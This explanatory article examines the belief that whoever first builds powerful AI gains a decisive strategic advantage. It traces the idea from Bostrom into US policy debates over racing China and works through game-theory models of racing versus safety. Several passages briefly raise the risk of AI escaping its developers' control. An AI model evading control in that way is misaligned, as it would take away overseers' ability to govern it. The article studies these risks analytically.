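# Belief in decisive advantage from AI and its effect on competition and restraint

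## What does it mean to say that the first to build powerful AI gains a decisive advantage?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead of the rest that it could dictate the future. Many AI executives and government officials now hold a version of this idea, that whoever first builds sufficiently powerful AI will gain a lasting advantage over everyone else.

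The belief matters because it makes delay seem more dangerous. A company that expects second place to mean a smaller share of the market can accept three more months of safety testing, but a government may decide that it cannot wait that long if it expects second place to mean permanent subordination to a rival.

### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all human cognitive work, though some definitions are stricter than others. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires it to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, from mathematics to literature, and to pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold, and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when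 it will arrive to differing definitions. Two forecasters who agree about the technology may name different years because one means AI that can do most paid work and the other means AI that transforms the whole economy.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) base their critique of racing on superintelligence because it offers the clearest case of a decisive military lead. With AGI, however, they point out that a country's advantage might come from spreading the technology through its economy rather than from developing it first.

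Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable models of its time, so a company that stops improving its models can lose that status as others advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by capability and sets no threshold for a model's size or the compute used to develop it.

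Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Researchers call a very rapid version an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues note that this feedback loop could operate through software, AI chip design and chip manufacturing capacity. They think its early stages are arguably visible already, since AI engineers now rely heavily on AI coding agents.

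### Decisive and ordinary advantages

Bostrom's definition of a decisive advantage is demanding, since the leading project must have technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He treated whether the leader would use those advantages as a separate question. It might suppress its competitors and form what he called a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, or it might hold back.

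A first-mover advantage is any benefit from being first, and it may be small or temporary. The first café to open beside a new railway station, for example, gets the best corner, its staff learn what commuters order, and some customers keep coming out of habit. But a second café can still open across the road a year later, sell better coffee and take half the trade, and the first owner can't prevent it. An owner with something like a decisive strategic advantage could keep every rival café closed for as long as he liked.

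Acceleration could turn a modest head start into a decisive one. In an example from Bostrom, a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the point where the AI itself does most of the work of improvement, and three more months at the faster pace that follows. A rival follows the same path six months behind. When the leader finishes in month twelve, the rival's AI is still three months from doing most of the work of improvement, and the rival will not finish until month eighteen. The leader is therefore the only holder of superintelligence for six months.

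If AI capabilities rose over decades, several projects would advance together and a six-month lead would matter little. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made a similar distinction between fast and slow progress in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter. He agreed that very fast change could give a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Otherwise, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

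### The claims inside the belief

The belief contains several claims, and each can be true or false:

1. Powerful AI is feasible soon.
2. The leader's gap over its rivals lasts or grows.
3. The gap converts into power over those rivals.
4. The leader can act before the rivals respond.
5. The leader keeps control of its own AI.

For illustration, someone who gave each of the five claims an 80% chance and treated them as independent would have to give the whole belief about a 33% chance. A person can therefore find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

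Opinion has moved towards the view that powerful AI is feasible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put a 50% chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that estimated timelines have since shortened quickly, and that many people expect AGI within a decade while a few maintain that it is already here. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive don't by themselves show who will benefit from it.

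It is more doubtful that the gap would last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. Dominance may depend on how far apart two actors are, so that one at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. Advocates of racing seem to imagine instead that AI at some level would dominate everything below it, including the level just beneath. Rivals can also narrow the gap by stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, or by distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one. An intelligence explosion would have the opposite effect, and researchers at the American policy institute RAND have modelled how feedback could widen an economic lead until the follower can no longer catch up.

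The claim about power is incomplete without an explanation of how better AI would let its owner coerce others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". According to Katzke and Futerman, military capability would have to jump extremely fast for the advantage to be decisive, because gradual gains would give other states time to build their own systems and keep rough parity. The new capability would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all a rival's capacity for nuclear retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a view, which they associate with the scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons,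 such as drones. On that view, a state with superior AI would still need time to manufacture those weapons.

Participants in Grace's reading group tested the claim against the American nuclear monopoly of 1945. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its few atomic bombs and quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. The disagreement can't be settled, but it suggests that sole possession of the strongest weapon may not be enough for domination. Grace added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found the same route much harder. That point applies to companies, which start with far fewer resources than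 a great power. Christiano described one exception: if AI research capacity abruptly became the resource that mattered most, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could find itself with 90%. He thought this was not too likely.

Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals can also use coercion or force to stop a project if they see early on that it will end in a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues observe that states have resorted to preventive war in the past when they feared a rival's decisive gain in power, but give two reasons to doubt that this would happen again: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. As more governments come to believe that the first to build powerful AI gains a decisive advantage, their reason to interfere grows stronger, and the leader becomes less likely to gain that advantage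 unopposed.

The claim about control often goes unstated. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building AGI, describes the hidden premise of the race as the belief that the state that develops AGI will control it, as with earlier technologies. If the AI escapes control, no government or company holds the advantage.

Assuming faster progress strengthens some of these claims but weakens the claim that the leader can control its AI. Very rapid improvement makes it more likely that the lead will grow and that the leader can act before anyone responds, but it also leaves less time to test each new system before the next one arrives. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is the scenario in which the theoretical risk of losing control is highest.

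### From the belief to a race

Belief in a decisive advantage does not by itself commit anyone to racing. By racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean that an actor's decisions about frontier AI are driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI before others do. Such an actor avoids rules and voluntary limits that would slow its own work, and tries to slow its competitors. They find four assumptions behind the case for doing this:

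- Building AGI, or some other very powerful AI, is technically feasible soon.
- An actor that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage. AGI would automate most or all labour and speed up technological progress, and the resulting economic and technological superiority would become military superiority.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who obtains that advantage. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use it to make totalitarian rule permanent.
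- Some other actor is already racing, or probably will.

Most of the five-part chain belongs to the assumption about decisive advantage. The assumptions about national security and about rivals add claims about other people's intentions. A government might accept that AGI confers world-dominating power and still take its time, because it trusted the likely winner or saw nobody else hurrying. The case for racing therefore needs evidence about rivals as well as about AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum address the version of this case based on national self-interest. A moral version would also need the premise that the world is much better off if a particular country wins.

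Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that unless AI can give a decisive strategic advantage, there is no AI race in the strict sense, because a race has a clearly defined goal. Countries compete over the size of their economies, but there is no "GDP race", since no level of output ends the contest. A decisive strategic advantage would end the contest over AI, and they do not see what else could. Reaching AGI is a poor finish line because people cannot agree on what counts as AGI. Without a decisive advantage at stake, most of the fear of losing would also disappear, because the countries that came second could not be dominated, at least if they acted together, and might eventually catch up.

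If an advantage is not decisive, a participant can lose some time and still compete in the next round. One can object that the distinction is partly a matter of definition, since companies hurry to release products without expecting to rule the world, and states may want even a temporary military edge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that AI progress would bring substantial benefits against competitors even without a decisive advantage.

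### Why a false belief still matters

Governments and companies act on the advantage they expect from powerful AI. Katzke and Futerman list awareness among the conditions for a race, because a state that did not know superintelligence could be decisive would have no motive to race for it. A state that wrongly expects a decisive advantage has the same motive to race as one whose expectation is correct.

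Suppose that officials in one country overestimate the advantage of building powerful AI first, so they relax safety rules and spend heavily on frontier AI. Officials in a second country, who had no such plans, see a rival racing to be first. They may conclude that the rival knows something, or that they cannot risk being wrong, and speed up too. The first country can then cite this response as proof that the race was real all along. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. The assumption that a rival is racing comes true, but this does not make AGI decisive, so the two countries could run a dangerous race for an advantage that does not exist.

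Fear of losing can do similar damage in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues consider the worry that advanced AI might let one side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. Some analysts, including the political scientist James Fearon, think countermeasures could defeat such an attempt. Even if they are right, a government that believed its weapons were about to become useless might be quicker to fire them.

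## Who holds this belief, and how did it spread?

The belief reached Washington through two groups. People worried about AI safety brought Bostrom's concept into think tanks and then into government. Separately, technology and defence companies had been warning since 2017 that the United States would fall behind China unless it spent more on AI or regulated AI less. By 2024 both groups were speaking of a race, but some people expected the winner to dominate everyone else permanently, while others claimed only that it is better to lead than to follow.

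### From Bostrom's readers to the White House

Bostrom's early readers mostly asked whether one small project could overtake the world. Grace's reading group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. One participant offered the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as a precedent, because a few hundred men with better technology had twice defeated millions. Others replied that disease and local rebels accounted for much of the Spanish success. Christiano thought the rest of the world was more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than to let it seize everyone's resources.

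Most of Christiano's objection no longer applies if the firm is replaced by a superpower, because no police force can confiscate the assets of the United States or China. The technology analyst Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that Bostrom had raised decisive strategic advantage when discussing whether AI development should be open or closed, not as a theory of great-power rivalry. Triolo dates the shift toward great-power rivalry to 2021 and 2022, when general concern about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to concern about China.

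Some people took part in both conversations. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, later defended the Spanish precedent in a comment to the reading group, arguing that an AI could also find local allies. The effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, has an encyclopedia entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* that recommends Kokotajlo's 2019 essay on how even gradual AI progress could produce such an advantage. Kokotajlo and colleagues later published a detailed scenario in which the United States and China race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the scenario predicts this race without endorsing it.

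American fear of losing to China has a different origin, a 2017 plan by China's State Council for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles noticed the plan at once, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), an investigation by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu. In a sponsored magazine article, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described the AI contest with China as at least as consequential as the space race.

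Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that the United States was not sufficiently prepared and that China's progress should concern all Americans. The commission wanted more federal money for AI research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. These proposals do not depend on permanent dominance, since a government that expected to trade the lead with China for decades would have good reason to adopt all of them.

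The two lines of thought came together in the Biden administration. Senior officials grew more concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Liu says three ideas became popular together in policy circles: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. Jason Matheny was a direct link between Bostrom and government. He had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, and then served at the National Security Commission. Liu names him among several people behind the 2022 export controls on advanced chips. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the think tanks that shaped the administration's thinking, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

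Shared employers and funders show how an idea could travel, but not that any particular official accepted it. Private conversations are better evidence. Liu cites reporters from the news site Axios, who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff had come back to China and the aim of stopping it from getting ahead in AI. These officials evidently meant what they said about China, but they could have wanted to stay ahead and still expected China to catch up one day. Critics such as Triolo and Alvin Graylin say most plainly that Washington believes in a *permanent* advantage. Graylin attributes this belief to policymakers in his paper *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Critics have some incentive, though, to describe the view they oppose in its strongest form.

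### Two essays from 2024

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, reasons from the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a US-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner estimates that the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology.

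Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If each year brought ten years of ordinary progress, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of technology, the gap between the coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He concludes that a couple of years' lead would mean "complete dominance", even over a rival with nuclear weapons, and finds it plausible that a few months could be enough during a rapid intelligence explosion.

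Aschenbrenner writes that a country months behind in AI could be left behind for good, and that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule impossible to overthrow. The Gulf War comparison, however, leaves out the time needed to build weapons. The coalition had already built its stealth aircraft and guided bombs when the war began, whereas a country with a two-year lead in AI would start with designs. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build more robot factories and produce weapons in enormous numbers, so the argument requires explosive growth in industry as well as in science. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress.

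Four months later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more guarded claim in *Machines of Loving Grace*. His current best guess was an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, expand its AI quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. The coalition would use the resulting advantage to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the contest and taking the same offer.

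Amodei says that the coalition needs a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", which democracies might then be able to turn into a lasting one. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a world in which the democratic predominance that followed the Cold War never ends. He does not expect the technology to bring this about automatically. Democracies would have to achieve it through diplomacy while they were ahead, which he thinks would be very difficult. If the alliance fell apart or its members refused to share, the lead could end.

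The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, wrote in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it was gaining support among people working on national security, AI safety and technology, and that some of them privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". Amodei himself was once wary of such a contest, warning in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to Triolo's essay in the Cairo Review.

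### The call for a Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* in November 2024. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, the first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover" (*US-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025), but he did not say that being first would bring a permanent advantage. His claim was weaker than the comparison with the atomic bomb, which suggests a decisive weapon. He mentioned the Apollo programme alongside the Manhattan Project because both worked through contracts with industry, and he expected an AGI project to do the same. Landing on the Moon first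 brought the United States prestige but did not enable it to stop other countries from landing later.

Two of Kuiken's answers show how belief in a race can persist with little evidence about rivals or the technology. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence services to report it. On that assumption, a lack of evidence that China is ahead is no reason to relax. When the interviewer raised the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. He acknowledged risks along the way, but his preference matters only if the government that builds AGI can control it.

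President Trump's administration kept the language of winning and put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan, but its members have not agreed on what the winner gets. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defined victory in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) as the moment when "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack", meaning American chips, models and software. That would be a commanding market position, which companies have won and lost before. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* recounts Trump's earlier reasoning that AI was going to happen anyway, so the United States had to take the lead over China. By September 2026 this had become "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a remark that Rendall and colleagues quote. The slogan doesn't specify the prize, which could be anything from higher exports to world domination.

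### Anthropic's position in 2026

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, rejects the race but also argues that a lead would last. It compares two futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and curbs distillation by Chinese companies, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

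Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, after which one side has conclusively won. It expects a continuing contest on four fronts: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and each country's political stability. It calls capability the most important front, but says China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply around the world. In the second future it describes, democracies have no security advantage over China in AI even though they developed the technology first, which is inconsistent with a belief that being first is decisive.

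The same paper argues that a lead in compute becomes "a durable lead in AI itself", because more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and better models then help build their successors. In its favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028 and attracts allies and talent, which extend it further. The paper thus claims much more than that leading is useful, but it makes the result depend on what governments do and does not predict permanent dominance.

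Anthropic also gives a reason for wanting a lead that is unrelated to domination. It argues that if Chinese developers are close behind, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety checks, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, which would restrict its Chinese competitors' access to chips and to models like its own, and would promote exports of American AI.

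### Do companies promote the race because it pays?

Liu's investigation draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor. It traces how the technology industry has used the story of a race with China to promote a wide range of policies. Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further in an earlier paper, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He wrote that the US-China race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and in significant respects remains one. He also wrote that many of its prominent promoters stood to gain from investment and permissive rules, and that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

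Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period, and that Scale received a $249 million deal in 2022. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the "AI War".

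Companies have used the same argument against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after a scandal over users' data and warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* lists a federal data protection law, a set of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill among the measures this argument was used against, and finds that it has since been used to support direct investment and subsidies as well. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all described AI as an international contest when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI has also cited the race in opposing limits on training with copyrighted material.

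These cases show that people can profit from promoting the race story, which is a reason to check their claims against independent evidence but does not prove that they are lying. Aschenbrenner was already raising money for an investment fund when his essay came out, as Lawfare noted at the time, and the fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. A cynic could have written the essay to attract investors, but someone who sincerely expected AI to decide the fate of the world would also buy shares in chip makers and power companies. Liu herself grants that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns.

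Inconsistent behaviour would be stronger evidence than profit that a firm doesn't hold the belief. Two years before his warning to the Senate, Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square, which Liu describes as a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (BusinessWorld, 2025) complained that Washington treats China as a bogeyman until American technology companies want to sell there. A firm that really expected the first country with AGI to rule the rest would hesitate to sell the other side what it needs to build AGI. This is a fair point against firms that profess the belief and also sell to China, but it doesn't apply to a company like Anthropic, which has lobbied consistently to keep chips out of China.

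The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI Arms Race With China* (2025) describes another shift, from executives' earlier support for open-source AI to talk of rivalry, and suggests that they had realised a race would be more profitable. The shift came just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to one of OpenAI's at a fraction of the training cost, so executives may simply have been alarmed.

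Commercial interest also doesn't easily explain where the belief came from. Bostrom and his readers had worked out the idea of a decisive advantage years before anyone could use it to win a contract. The government's response then hurt a large part of the industry. Triolo estimates the cost of the chip controls to Nvidia, AMD, Intel and many of their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing by Yujia He and Richard Heeks, finds that the people driving this framing are largely state actors and policy pundits who see AI as a matter of national security. Liu's own account gives a large role to foundations and think tanks, including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder, so on this point the investigation does not favor its backers.

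Companies have mostly needed only the weaker claim. To win a contract or an exemption, a lobbyist has to persuade officials that falling behind China would be harmful, but not that the winner would dominate forever. Wang told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into warfare fastest and most effectively will win. By that standard, the winner need not be the country that invents the technology first. In August 2026, Zuckerberg was still asking for measures to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Corporate interest therefore better explains why warnings about China are so common in Washington than why some people expect permanent dominance.

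### How common is the belief?

In June 2025, two Axios journalists wrote that Trump, Biden and virtually everyone who studies geopolitics believed America must keep its economic and early AI advantages or face the possibility of a world dominated by communist China. This was their impression of elite opinion, not a count. We also can't tell from quotations by prominent people how many of their colleagues agree.

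Surveys of AI researchers provide firmer numbers on a related belief, that AI will greatly speed up technological progress. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the participants in the 2023 expert survey saw at least an even chance that progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Such acceleration is part of the case for a decisive advantage, but a researcher could expect it to happen in several countries at once. To measure belief in a decisive advantage, a survey would have to ask researchers, company staff and officials how long they think a lead would last and what the leader could do to everyone else in that time.

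## How does the expected prize change the choice between speed and caution?

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, can help locate the point at which fear of coming second outweighs the case for caution. Its models of AI races are simple, and nobody can measure most of the quantities in them, but researchers can use them to change one belief at a time and see whether the best choice changes.

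### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal brings a lighter sentence whatever the other suspect does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Promising beforehand to stay silent doesn't help, because each would still gain by breaking the promise. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950.

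In a coordination game, each player does best by matching the other. Two hunters can bring down a stag if both wait for it, while either can catch a hare alone. Neither wants to leave if the other is staying, but a hunter who suspects his partner is about to go after a hare will go after one too.

Game theorists call a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium when neither player would gain by changing alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both players betray. The stag hunt has two, since the hunters can both wait or both leave. If AI development resembles the prisoner's dilemma, countries will break an agreement to go slowly unless they are punished for it. If it resembles the stag hunt, they may only need to convince each other that they intend to keep the agreement.

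### RAND's two-country model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a model of two countries to show that the kind of game they are playing can depend on the prize. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to reducing risks. Exactly one country will develop AGI. The winner receives A, and the follower receives B, its gain from adopting AGI after the other country has built it.

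If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is below 50%. Acceleration by either country harms both by an amount c, through effects such as misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

Suppose the other country is cautious. Caution is then worth 0.5A + 0.5B, while acceleration is worth (1 − x)A + xB − c. Acceleration is therefore better when

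(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The term 0.5 − x is how much acceleration raises the chance of winning, and A − B is how much better winning is than following.

Now suppose the other country accelerates. Both countries then bear the cost c whatever the first one does, so c does not affect its choice. Accelerating in response gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive if winning is better than following. In this model, a country should therefore always answer acceleration with acceleration, however dangerous AGI may be. If the gain exceeds c, the country should accelerate even against a cautious rival, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma; if the gain is smaller than c, they are in a coordination game.

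For example, let A be 100, x be 0.3 and c be 10. The table gives one country's payoffs under two beliefs about what happens to the follower.

| This country | The other country | Payoff if B = 20 | Payoff if B = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 60 | 80 |
| Accelerates | Cautious | 66 | 78 |
| Cautious | Accelerates | 34 | 62 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 70 |

If following is worth only 20, a country does better by accelerating whether its rival is cautious (66 rather than 60) or accelerates too (50 rather than 34). Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although mutual caution would have given them 60. If following is worth 60, a country with a cautious rival does better to stay cautious, so mutual caution becomes stable. The turning point is a B of 50. The two cases differ only in what the countries believe about the follower's fate, since AGI is equally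 dangerous in both and hurrying improves the odds by the same amount.

Stable caution still requires trust. With B at 60, a country that holds back gains 2 if its rival is cautious but loses 8 if its rival accelerates, so it should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will be cautious. With B at 90, it would need to be only 20% sure. As views of the prize become less extreme, cooperation therefore first becomes possible with a high level of trust, and then requires less.

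Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the benefits and risks in the same way. If they don't, one believer can be enough to start a race. Suppose one government thinks following is worth 20 and the other thinks it is worth 60. The first accelerates regardless of what its rival does. The second prefers mutual caution, but once it expects the first to accelerate, it accelerates too, because 70 is better than 62.

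### When countries can change course

Governments can revise their plans as they learn more, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose repeatedly. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI doesn't arrive. If it doesn't, the countries collect smaller returns from ordinary AI progress. Each country's return is C if both are cautious and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the cautious country gets E. The game ends when AGI arrives.

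If each country has to pick one pace and keep to it, mutual caution is stable when

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

The left side is the temptation to accelerate in the one-off game, weighted by how soon AGI is likely to arrive. In the example with B at 20, that temptation is 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the return from shared caution must exceed the return from accelerating alone by about 0.67 per round. If the chance is 50%, the gap must be 6. Believing that AGI is near therefore adds to the effect of believing in a large prize. The condition is also hard to meet because a country that accelerates alone might well earn more from ordinary AI progress, which would make F larger than C.

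Cooperation becomes easier if countries can react to each other. Abraham and colleagues examine a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both countries stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Their condition for lasting caution can be rearranged as

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

If the returns from ordinary progress are zero and B stays at 20, lasting caution is worth 60. A country that breaks away gets 66 if AGI arrives in that round, before its rival can respond, and 50 if AGI arrives later. Breaking away is the better choice only if AGI is more than 62.5% likely to arrive in that first round. So the belief that produced a prisoner's dilemma in the one-off game is compatible with lasting caution, as long as each country would notice a breach well before AGI arrived.

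The repeated model makes two assumptions that favour cooperation. The first is that nobody knows which round will be the last. If the number of rounds were fixed and known, each country would accelerate in the final one, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The second is that a head start disappears as soon as the rival responds, because the odds return to 50–50. If an early lead instead tended to grow, countries would gain more from cheating.

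### How much safety will developers give up?

RAND's countries can only choose between two speeds. An older model lets developers choose any level of safety, and it also shows how their choices depend on what they know about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. The model works in four steps:

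1. Chance gives each team a level of capability between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1.
3. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. They call e enmity, but a team can have a high e without disliking its rivals. If it expects the winner to dominate everyone, its e is close to 1 because it regards losing as almost as bad as a disaster. A high e therefore has much the same effect as a low B in RAND's model.

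Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. It also raises the risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s equals µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they fear losing more (higher e) or face more competitors (higher n), and more precautions when capability matters more than corner-cutting (higher µ).

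If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful, while weak teams take more risks. With two teams and e = 1, each team sets its safety level at half its capability, up to the maximum safety level.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and e is 1, so defeat is as bad as disaster. The follower then loses nothing by dropping all its precautions. To stay ahead, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could be completely safe and still win.

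The formulas in the paper give these disaster risks when µ is 2:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, halving the harm teams expect from losing nearly halves the risk in both two-team cases where teams have some information.

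The table also shows why more information can be harmful. When teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from weak teams, and a weak team can win only if all its rivals are weak too. Making capabilities public shifts the danger to close contests at the top, which can happen even between two very strong teams. Such contests are more common than a field of only weak teams, especially when capabilities vary widely. However, public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. Extra teams can even reduce risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be weak.

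### Luck, secrecy and false information

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their version has two states and a number, m, that sets how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race. A state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and 99% if m is 50.

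Emery-Xu and colleagues call m "decisiveness", but it is different from a decisive strategic advantage. It concerns who wins, while the value of winning enters the model through enmity. They write that enmity can be high because states are already rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that losing would endanger a state's security. They would not expect much corner-cutting over a new tank or fighter jet, even between bitter rivals, because coming second would do so little harm.

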